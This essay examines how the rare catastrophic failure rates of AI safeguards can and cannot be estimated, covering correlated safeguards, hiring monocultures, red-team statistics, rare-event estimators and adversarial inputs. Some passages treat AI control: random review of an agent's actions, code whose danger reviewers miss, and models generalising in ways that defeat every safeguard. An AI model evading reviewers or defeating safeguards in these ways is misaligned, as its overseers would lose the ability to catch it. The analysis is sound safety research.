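Suppose a developer uses the three cheap techniques, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 0.1 percent. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that the model generalises dangerously in a way that defeats all three, the chance of total failure is slightly over 5 percent, about 50 times higher. Adding seven more safeguards with the same weakness would leave it at about 5 percent. This 5 percent corresponds to C in Littlewood and Rushby's formula.

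Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour techniques that fail in different circumstances, even if those techniques are less reliable individually. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. Adding an independent one that fails 20 percent of the time reduces the chance that both fail to 2 percent. Adding one that fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the first has also failed, reduces it only to 5 percent. Dung and Mai consider debate and representation engineering a promising pair because their weaknesses mostly differ, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system.

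This comparison gives a reason not to multiply, but it doesn't provide a better number. Dung and Mai describe it as exploratory, and it is based on argument rather than measured failures. Two techniques can share a failure mode and still rarely fail together, if the condition that triggers it is rare or defeats each of them only occasionally. Some entries are also open to dispute. The table above follows their summary, but their text describes iterated amplification as prone to deception and collusion as well.

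### Ten employers and one model

A similar calculation applies to job applicants who need at least one offer. Suppose that ten employers each reject 10 percent of applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰. If they all use the same model with the same cutoff, the chance is 10 percent. Among a million applicants, all ten employers would reject 100,000 people if they used the same model, and probably nobody if they decided independently. Using the same model also raises the proportion of applicants accepted by all ten, from about 35 percent to 90 percent.

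An auditor who checked each employer separately would find the same rejection rate in both cases, and could also find the same rate in every demographic group. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes the worry that a shared algorithm could lock particular applicants out of a market.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this pattern outcome homogenization. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. In the example with ten employers, the value is 0.1 ÷ 10⁻¹⁰, or one billion.

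In one set of experiments, researchers trained several models to predict different facts about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source. In the German credit data, this happened even though the two groups of models had almost identical error rates. The overlap in failures was also larger when measured by individual than by racial group, so an audit by race could miss it.

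Sharing a larger component had mixed effects. Image models built on the same general-purpose model had less overlap in their failures than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. So a developer can't infer how often two systems will fail together just from knowing that they share a component.

Commercial systems tend to fail on the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) covers 11 datasets, each tested on systems from three companies. On all 11, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one dataset of spoken digits, the systems had error rates of 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 percent. Independent errors would have made all three wrong on about 2.7 percent of the recordings, but all three were wrong on 12.9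 percent.

Improving one system often did little for the people whom all three had failed. Of the errors a system could have corrected, 27 percent were on cases that both rivals also got wrong, but these cases made up only 10 percent of the errors it did correct. When Amazon's sentiment analysis system corrected 303 errors on one dataset, at least one rival had got each of those cases right.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real hiring, analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, its algorithms recommended rejecting 4 percent from all ten, which is more than chance would predict. In a simulation of people applying more widely, applicants needed to apply to 25 positions to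 bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

Only 42 models served more than one company, so most of this overlap did not come from employers sharing a model. But pymetrics reused each applicant's game results for 330 days, so different models often scored a person on the same data. In the simulation, each applicant received recommendations from at least 52 of the 495 models.

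For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The pattern of rejections was about what independent decisions would produce. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the economists had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to reject the same ones. The pymetrics data includes no separate measure of applicants' ability, so some of the people rejected everywhere may have been poor candidates for all the jobs they chose.

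Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object to the comparison between 10 percent and 10⁻¹⁰. The comparison assumes that each employer hires everyone above a fixed score, so more people would be hired if employers decided independently. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one either way. If employers hire one after another, a candidate who comes second at the first company may come first among the remaining candidates at the next, even if both use the same ranking.

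This is a good objection to claims about unemployment, though a shared model may still change who is left out. It doesn't apply to speech recognisers, since one can start working for an additional person without failing someone else. It doesn't apply to AI safeguards either, because there is no fixed number of catastrophes to distribute. Hedden and Raghavan also mention that sharing one algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove. Similarly, a developer who discovers a fault in an AI model can correct every copy, provided the first failure leaves her able to.

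### Whether a claim about a design is still aggregate

A developer could claim that her model will fail on at most one run in a billion, or that there is at most a 1 percent chance it contains a fault that could cause a catastrophe. O2, the premise that catastrophe targets describe a population of deployments, fits the first claim but not the second. Either every deployment of the model has the fault or none does, so the 1 percent is not the share of deployments that will go wrong. One reason to use such probabilities, according to *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, is the need to assess whether a single system will go its whole lifetime without failing.

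The critic can answer that the 1 percent is still an average, but over all the programs that a given development process might produce. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining a program as a random draw from that population. The probability of imperfection is then the share of those programs that contain a critical fault.

That population is much harder to study than a population of runs. A developer can run one model a billion times, but she won't train a billion models by the same process, and she will probably change the process before training the next one. Littlewood and Rushby admit that this interpretation is harder to give than the one for ordinary failure rates. They also say that assessors' numbers represent beliefs and have no meaning "in-the-world". A population of imaginary designs is weak support for R1, the premise that a rate needs a stable population of trials, unless someone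 can say which real designs resemble the imaginary ones.

Regulators who oversee many developers have a more realistic population. If 100 companies each release a model with a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic fault, the expected number of faulty models is one. The chance that at least one model is faulty is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, but only if the companies' mistakes are independent. If they all rely on the same training methods and tests, the chance could be as low as 1 percent, but then if one model were faulty, all 100 would be.

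## What testing can show about very rare failures

The calculations so far have mostly taken failure rates as given. But a developer has to find out her model's failure rate, and it may be too small to measure with the tests she can run. As explained earlier, that alone would be a difference of degree, because the rate would still exist.

Arithmetic mostly determines how small a failure rate testing can confirm. Whether a fixed rate exists at all is a separate question, so we assume for now that requests always come from the same distribution and that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use.

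### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without failing. If its failure rate per trial is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. A tester can rule out any rate that would make the result very unlikely, say less than 5 percent. The borderline rate satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

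p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the test rules out failure rates above about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. This means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5 percent of such tests would finish without a failure. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is below 3/n, because that chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

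An engineer confirming the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour this way would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one unit or 342 years on 1,000 units running in parallel. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The fleet of 100 airplanes described earlier flies about ten million hours in 33 years. If a particular failure never happened in that time, she could conclude only that its rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 300 times the limit.

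AI models accumulate trials much faster. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so three billion requests take a little over a day. But someone would have to check all the answers, and a developer who relies on users for the trials learns about a catastrophe only after it happens. Before release, developers typically have hundreds or thousands of test prompts.

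The rule also helps interpret published results. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no instance of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. That rules out rates above about 1 in 930. If people ran the model a million times a day on similar tasks, the result would still allow more than 1,000 instances a day.

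### Redundancy, debugging and other evidence

In 1993, Butler and Finelli considered two ways of avoiding such long tests and rejected both. The first is redundancy. Separate versions of a program may share faults, so engineers can't multiply the versions' failure rates and have to measure how often they fail on the same input. If that happens at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, observing it takes as long as testing the complete system.

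The second, a reliability growth model, fits a curve to the times between failures as programmers find and fix faults, then extends the curve to predict how reliable the program has become. Suppose a program has six faults, which cause failures at rates of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and so on down to 10⁻⁸ per hour. Testers will wait 1,000 hours on average for the first to appear and 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years, for the last. Until programmers fix that last fault, the program's failure rate is at least ten times the aviation limit. If testers stop earlier and extend the curve, they will have no failures in the extended range to check it against.

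Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, expressed the limit in terms of belief. If a tester starts with almost no opinion about a program, and it then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is roughly

t ÷ (t + s).

A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore justify even odds that the system will run for another thousand hours without one, but only about a one-in-a-million chance that it will do so for another billion. A tester who claims a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour after a thousand-hour test must have believed the rate was close to that before the test began.

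She might have had good reasons, such as records of similar products, a careful development process or a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining such evidence with testing supports stronger claims than testing alone, but thought the improvement was too small to solve the problem. A proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong, and nobody knows how to convert the quality of a development process into a failure rate. These arguments are about the evidence for a failure rate, and give no reason to doubt that the program has one.

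### What a clean test of an AI model is worth

Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies similar reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. The paper is a preprint from a security vendor's research arm, but its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and the main formulas are correct.

Instead of setting an upper bound, Kaur compares two hypotheses. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to either 0.1 percent of test prompts, which would be an elevated risk, or 0.05 percent, which would be acceptable. AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. If none of them produces a harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is

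[(1 − 0.001) ÷ (1 − 0.0005)]^520 ≈ 0.77.

A clean result is 0.77 times as likely if the risk is elevated as if the risk is acceptable. A ratio of 1 would mean the result was no evidence either way. Someone who began with even odds would lower their probability of elevated risk from 50 percent to about 44 percent after a clean result.

More prompts would help, but the number needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate. To halve the odds that a model has failure rate p rather than p/2, a tester needs about 1.39/p trials without a failure. With 100,000 trials, she can do this only for rates above about 1.4 in 100,000. The table gives approximate numbers of trials for several rates, including how many without a failure are needed for 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher.

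| Failure rate | 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher | Halve the odds of this rate against half of it | Cut those odds to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 140 | 910 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,400 | 9,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 14,000 | 92,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1.4 billion | 9.2 billion |

Kaur's choice of comparison adds to the difficulty, because a rate is harder to distinguish from half that rate than from zero. If the safe alternative were a model that never failed, the ratio for 520 clean prompts would be 0.59 instead of 0.77. With 100,000 clean trials, a tester could halve the odds for rates down to about 0.7 in 100,000. That limit is half what it is under Kaur's comparison, which makes little difference to someone interested in a rate of one in a billion.

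Kaur says that clean results can be valuable and that, above a certain rate, they outweigh a single observed failure. This is true of the strength of the evidence, but it can mislead readers about which hypothesis the evidence supports. With 520 prompts, the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13 percent. Above about 0.27 percent, a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis, because the riskier model would probably have failed more often. At 1 percent, both results favour the safer hypothesis, and a clean result is 1.4 times as strong as a single failure.

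These calculations assume independent trials, but many test prompts are variations on a few templates. If 520 prompts come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between the results within a family, they provide roughly as much information as 274 independent prompts. The failure rate also depends on whether it is measured per prompt or per response. Kaur cites a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the failure rate per prompt but not per response, although a response is what a user receives.

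A developer can learn more from a better test than from a larger one. Suppose a campaign by expert attackers would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. By Kaur's calculation, a tester would need about 4,400 clean prompts to learn as much about a rate of 0.1 percent. However, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the attackers try 100 prompts, because each attempt builds on the last. The developer also has to know how often the campaign succeeds against dangerous models, which laboratories rarely report.

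### Extrapolating from the most dangerous requests

A language model's answers vary, so a tester who records only whether each prompt led to a failure discards information. A prompt that the model refused once might still produce a failure on one attempt in 10,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest one among many more prompts.

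The tester measures or calculates the elicitation probability p of each of 100 to 1,000 prompts. She converts each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. She then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. She extends the line to estimate the score that only one prompt in 100,000, for instance, would exceed. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations, predicts this straight-line pattern for many distributions.

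As a simplified example, suppose the top prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top prompt in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Extending the line assumes it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The top prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 1 in 460, and the top prompt in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A model that looked safe in a test of 1,000 prompts might therefore be fairly easy to misuse at a larger scale.

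Jones and colleagues tried this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 percent were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts were too low about a third of the time. Most of these tests measured how likely the model was to produce one particular sentence, which is easy to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, 75 percent of the forecasts were correct about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

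The largest populations in these experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, because the researchers needed to know the true answer. They expect the line to extend to billions of requests. It might, but anyone who relies on that is in the same position as users of reliability growth models.

The method also assumes that test prompts and real requests come from the same distribution, and that users don't adjust their requests in response to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release, which would help if future users behave like past ones.

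### Making failures more common on purpose

Other researchers estimate how often a model's varying answers to a single prompt would be failures. They use importance sampling, altering the model so that it fails more often and then correcting for the alteration. If a failing answer has probability p under the real model and q under the altered one, they count it as p/q of a failure. The average count per run then equals the real failure rate, provided that the altered model can produce every kind of failure the real one can.

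The correction can go badly wrong with a limited sample. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, with probabilities of 10⁻⁹ and 9 × 10⁻⁹, so the true failure rate is 10⁻⁸. The altered model fails in the first way on 10 percent of runs but in the second way on only one run in a million. In 1,000 runs, the tester will see about 100 failures of the first kind. The correction counts each as 10⁻⁸ of a failure, which gives an estimate of 10⁻⁹, ten times too low. The second kind has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing. If it does, it counts as 0.009 of a failure, and the estimate is about 900 times too high. The method is correct on average over many repetitions, but almost every estimate is wrong by a factor of about ten or more.

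*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this problem while training the altered model. The tester supplies a prompt, a definition of the failure and a second measure that tends to rise when the failure becomes more likely. The training raises that measure but penalises large departures from the original model, so that the altered model is less likely to fail mostly in one way. The tester then draws new answers and applies the correction.

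They tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2, a small language model released in 2019, 95 percent of estimates using 128 samples each were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Ordinary sampling would take around 100 billion runs to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within about 10 percent.

Most of these events were the appearance of a chosen word or word fragment in the model's answer. The researchers could calculate the true probabilities from the probabilities the model gave each successive token, the small unit of text it writes. No similar shortcut exists for events such as an agent deleting important data, so nobody can yet check whether the method would be as accurate for them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights seen in a sample can't prove that the altered model has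 covered every way of failing.

Training a model to avoid some failure changes its next-token probabilities. Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, creates altered models by reversing that change and continuing past the original model until failures become common. It first samples answers, without checking them for failures, to find how far to go. It then checks about 1,000 answers from one altered model to measure the failure rate, and uses the token probabilities of the failed answers to estimate how quickly that rate changes as the alteration shrinks. Finally, it extends a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, back to the real models.

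Suppose 10 percent of answers fail four steps beyond the original model, and the failure rate appears to drop tenfold with each step back. The original model would then have a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, and the safer model, one step further back, 10⁻⁶. If the rate actually drops by a factor of only 10⁰·⁸, or about 6.3, per step, the safer model's true rate is 10⁻⁵, ten times the estimate.

The researchers compared ALE's estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates, as low as a few in 100,000, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the counts. The failures were insecure pieces of code, such as a password check whose running time could leak information about the password. Importance sampling was often more accurate than ALE when failures took one form. But for one task where the altered model had produced none of the real model's forms of failure, importance sampling's estimate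 was about 77 times too low, while ALE's was 31 percent too high. All the evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

Liu and colleagues estimate the failure rate of an unmodified model by changing how they sample its answers. Their method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones. Each answer has a weight, which the method adjusts so that each group's total weight stays the same. At the end, the weights of the failed answers add up to the estimated failure rate. The estimate is correct on average however the tester groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it vary widely between runs.

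One test estimated how often a small story-writing model would continue a particular opening with toxic text. The best version of the method gave an average of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, against a reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, an apparent error of 1 percent. This match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because chance could easily have shifted the reference value by a quarter. That value came from about a million ordinary samples, which would have included only about 13 toxic stories. The method's figure was also an average over 40 runs, and the spread between runs was larger than that average.

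The method is more useful if a developer later changes which events count as failures. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxic text and reused the old samples, the methods that alter the model underestimated the new rate by about 60 percent, because their samples were concentrated on the old definition. Liu and colleagues' own estimates were off by 1 to 14 percent.

### Estimates from inside the model

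All three of those experiments used fixed prompts, so they don't show how often the failures would occur across the requests that people send. Wu and Hilton, researchers at the Alignment Research Center, instead studied how often a particular token would be a model's most likely next token when inputs are drawn from a stated distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares Wu and Hilton's methods with a new one.

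Two of Wu and Hilton's methods search for inputs that make the model produce a given token, then adjust their estimates to account for the search, as in importance sampling. For the rarest tokens, they often find no such input and estimate a probability of zero, which could falsely reassure a developer.

A third method uses the model's activations, the internal numbers it uses to calculate the next token. The tester runs the model on a sample of inputs and splits each set of activations into the part that most directly affects the target token and a remainder. She combines every first part with every remainder, so 1,000 inputs give a million combinations. Some of these bring the model closer to choosing the token than any real input did. The estimate is the share of combinations that would make the model choose it. This works well only if the two parts vary independently, and Parulekar and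 Liu found that the estimates were generally too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

One method for estimating how often a model produces a rare token fits a distribution to the model's activations and works in stages. It draws a set of artificial activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, then copies and varies them before raising the threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each stage, so keeping one in ten at each of six stages gives 10⁻⁶. Errors also multiply, so if each share were 10 percent too high, the estimate would be 77 percent too high. The fitted distribution can also be wrong in the extremes, where accuracy matters most.

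Parulekar and Liu tested these methods on models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than commercial systems, and on events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat Wu and Hilton's activation method on two of the models and roughly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method did better because most of its errors were overestimates, so a developer worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer it. They estimated the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in that sample, so the reference values are rough for the rarest events.

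The Alignment Research Center is interested in such tiny probabilities mainly as a stand-in for worst-case behaviour. A failure that is very rare on one distribution of inputs can become common if the inputs change. Developers can train a model not to fail on the dangerous inputs they have found, but they may be unable to find them all. If an estimate based on the model's activations can detect a tendency to fail without an example of a failing input, developers could instead train the model so that the estimate falls.

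For now, researchers can't estimate probabilities small enough to guarantee that a model never fails. The models in these experiments have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so there are about 7 × 10⁴⁶ possible inputs that are ten tokens long. If all are equally likely, a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ still allows almost 7 × 10³⁷ of them to cause a failure. To be sure that none does, a developer would have to show that the rate is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷. Training might reduce the true rate that far, but no test of the kind described here could confirm it.

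A less demanding aim is to limit how much inputs can differ between testing and use. If a developer knows that no input is more than 1,000 times as common in use as in her test distribution, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ in testing implies at most 10⁻⁶ in use. Existing test sets offer little basis for such a limit. Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that, on one measure, the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. The test prompts might still resemble requests from people trying to cause harm, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those requests. Without some link between the test distribution and real use, a test with no failures sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use, because the failures could all lie among requests that users send often but the test almost never includes.

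## When an adversary chooses the inputs

A test with no failures is least informative when someone chooses the inputs to cause a failure. Defenders of the contrast rely on this case to support R2, the premise that an adversary removes the stability a failure rate needs.

Suppose an AI model fails on exactly one of the 10¹² inputs it can receive. If users choose inputs at random and send a million requests a day, the model will fail on average about once every 2,700 years. An attacker who knows the failing input can make it fail with one request. The failure rate is still 10⁻¹², but that rate describes inputs chosen at random, and the attacker chose this one deliberately.

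Now suppose that one request in a billion comes from someone who knows the failing input. The failure rate in use is then about 10⁻⁹, a thousand times the rate in testing, and the operator can expect a failure roughly every three years. If someone posts the input online and such requests rise to one in a million, the operator can expect a failure every day. The rate in use depends almost entirely on how many people know the input and want to use it, which no test of the model measures.

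Attackers usually have to find such an input first. A million blind guesses would give an attacker only a one-in-a-million chance. But if each response lets him rule out half of the remaining inputs, he needs about 40 attempts, because 2⁴⁰ is slightly more than 10¹². So an input can be extremely rare in a random sample and still be easy to find. Testers can also miss an input however many prompts they sample, for instance if all their prompts are in plain English and the attacker writes his in a cipher.

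A critic can reply that developers should measure failure rates under real attacks, as operators of email filters can with spam. R2 is therefore too strong if it means that adversaries always make rates unstable. The reply works less well for catastrophes, because there may be few attackers and the first successful attack may cause the catastrophe.

### Random inspections

Some probabilities hold whatever an attacker does. Suppose a smuggler wants to bring a weapon through one of ten ports, and a defender can inspect only one. If she always inspects the busiest port, she will never catch a smuggler who knows this. If she chooses a port at random and keeps the result secret, she catches him with probability 1 in 10 whichever port he uses, even if he knows exactly how she makes her choice.

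Let L(x, r) = 1 if attack x succeeds when the defender's random draw is r, and 0 if it fails. Her guarantee has the form

max E[L(x, r)] ≤ ε, over all attacks x, for r drawn by the defender.

Here ε is 0.9. The maximum is taken over everything the smuggler might do, and the average only over the defender's random draws, so the defender doesn't need to estimate the smuggler's preferences.

The best probability of inspecting each target depends on how many people an attack there would kill. Suppose a defender can inspect only one of two ports, and a weapon would kill 900 people if it came through the large port and 100 if it came through the small one. If she always inspects the large port, the attacker can use the small one and kill 100 people. If she tosses a fair coin, he chooses the large port and causes 450 expected deaths. If she inspects the large port with 90 percent probability, he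 causes 90 expected deaths at either port, which is the lowest maximum she can guarantee.

This is a serious problem for the claim that adversaries make probability inapplicable. R1, the premise that a rate needs a stable population of trials, is true here, but the defender creates that population by picking ports at random. A defender who always inspects port 3, and believes the smuggler is equally likely to use any of the ten, also puts her chance of catching him at 1 in 10. But her number is a credence about his behaviour, and he can make it badly wrong by learning her habit.

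The guarantee is still weak. It applies to each attempt separately, so a smuggler who sends ten weapons on ten different days will almost certainly get at least one through. It also assumes an inspection always finds the weapon. If the smuggler has a container that inspectors can't see into, he succeeds every time, and randomising the choice of port makes no difference.

### The cryptographic standard

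Cryptographers make a much stronger promise of the same form. A common standard for an encryption scheme is that every attacker limited to a stated amount of computation succeeds with probability at most ε. This bound must hold even for the worst-case attacker, and the probability comes largely from the random choice of a secret key.

A key of 128 random bits has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. An attacker who tests a trillion keys a second for a year tries about 3 × 10¹⁹ of them, so the chance of finding the right one is about one in 10¹⁹. With a thousand times as many computers, the chance would be a thousand times higher but still negligible. We can calculate these chances without estimating how many attackers there are or what they want to read.

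That calculation covers only attackers who guess keys. To cover every attacker within the budget, cryptographers usually have to assume that some mathematical problem is hard. They have good reasons to believe this, including decades of failed attempts at solving such problems, but mostly no proofs. So security still depends on a belief about how hard a problem is, though not on one about how an attacker will behave. The promise also doesn't cover someone who steals the key or bribes its owner.

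An adversary therefore invalidates a probability estimated by sampling inputs, but not necessarily one that comes from the defender's own randomness. A critic can fairly say that even the strictest security standard allows a stated probability of failure. One reply is that this probability must hold for the worst attacker as well as for typical ones, so it isn't the average over cases that O2 describes.

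### Whether trained models offer anything similar

A developer could copy the port inspector by reviewing a random 10 percent of an AI agent's actions before they take effect. If the agent needs 20 harmful actions to cause a disaster, and the developer selects each action independently, the probability that she reviews at least one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If the agent needs only one, the probability is 10 percent. This works only if reviewers recognise a harmful action when they see one. If the agent can write code whose danger they can't detect, that code can pass even when they review it.

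Randomised smoothing, a method for protecting image classifiers, comes closer to the cryptographic standard. An attacker can often fool a classifier with changes to an image that are too small for people to notice. To prevent this, the developer adds random noise to many copies of the image and uses the classifier's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier gives the same answer on at least 99 percent of noisy copies, then no change smaller than about 2.33σ can alter the most common answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The developer has to estimate the 99 percent from a finite number of copies, which leaves a small probability of error that comes from her own sampling and not from the attacker.

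The result covers every small change, including ones nobody has thought of. But it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it was right. And someone seeking help with a biological weapon can write any request, not just a slightly altered version of a harmless one.

For a language model, the equivalent of the cryptographic standard would be a proof that every prompt has at most probability ε of producing a catastrophic answer, counting only the randomness in how the model samples its words. If ε were 10⁻⁹, an attacker who sent a million prompts would have at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The rare-failure estimators described earlier don't provide such a proof, because they work from samples or fixed prompts.

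Searching harder for failures doesn't provide it either. Christiano gives an example in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would uncover 24 failures, and a thousand years would uncover only about ten more. He also considers formal verification, proving that no input leads to bad behaviour. This is difficult because large models are very hard to prove things about, and because someone has to define "bad behaviour" precisely enough for a proof. The cryptographer has an easier job, because "the attacker learned the key" is already a precise event.

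### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts had a similar argument about terrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by risk. Its contractor, Battelle, adapted the event tree, a method from nuclear safety that divides an accident into a sequence of steps and gives each a probability. Experts supplied the probabilities for terrorists' decisions, such as which pathogen or target to choose.

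DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to review the method. The council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007) was fairly mild. In it, the council noted that event trees, which come from engineering, were not designed to model intelligent adversaries, and suggested supplementing expert estimates with methods such as red teams, in which people play the attacker. The final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), was much harsher. The council had also found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results.

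In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five members of the review committee illustrated their objection with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argued that experts using the DHS method would have given small probabilities to terrorists choosing the World Trade Center as a target and airplanes as a weapon. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk seem insignificant.

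This shows less than it seems to, because the experts would have multiplied the probabilities of events that aren't independent. If four choices with a probability of 1 percent each all belong to one plan, the chance of all four could be close to 1 percent instead of 10⁻⁸. A critic who believes in expected harm would say the calculation is wrong and correct it.

More broadly, the committee recommended using terrorists' goals and options to calculate what they would do. Its draft report said that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Parnell and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The first represents both sides' decisions in a single model, the second has the attacker respond to visible defences and the defender respond to the attack, and the third uses game theory with uncertain consequences.

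Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt defended the use of probabilities in a note that DHS (2008) commissioned and attached to its response. They agreed that terrorists adapt, but argued that analysts can estimate the probability of each attack from current defences and intelligence, then revise the estimates when defences change. They thought analysts could at least compare attacks, for example by judging a radiological attack more likely than a nuclear one because it is easier to carry out. DHS also polled seven risk experts. Five agreed that event trees and probabilistic analysis were useful for terrorism, and the other two wanted to add other methods without dropping these. The question was about the tools in general, though, and the experts may not have known the 2006 assessment.

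Brown and Cox, who had both served on the committee, attacked this defence with invented examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). In one example, analysts rank five attacks by likelihood, and a terrorist who learns the ranking chooses the third. He avoids the top two because he expects the defender to be ready for them, and the bottom two because they seem too hard. Whatever ranking the analysts produced, his response to it would make it wrong. A different terrorist might choose whichever attack the analysts consider most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would predict his choice.

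Secrecy would prevent both problems, but the next example doesn't depend on a leak. A terrorist can carry out plan A, which has a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the death toll from a successful attack to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both. If she assumes that he will choose B because it is more likely to work, she should put all her resources into defending against B.

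But the terrorist may be able to find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60 percent chance that it would, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he tries A, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives in expectation, and dividing the defences saves 576,000. If he can research both plans, he attacks only when one of them is sure to work, and in this example he chooses A if both would. The figures give the following expected deaths:

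| What the terrorist can research | Defend against A | Defend against B | Divide the defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Plan B only | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

When the defender doesn't know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend the minimax choice, which is to divide the defences, with a maximum of 144,000 expected deaths. Every number the rule compares here is an expected harm. Dividing the defences adds 60,000 expected deaths if the terrorist can't in fact research anything.

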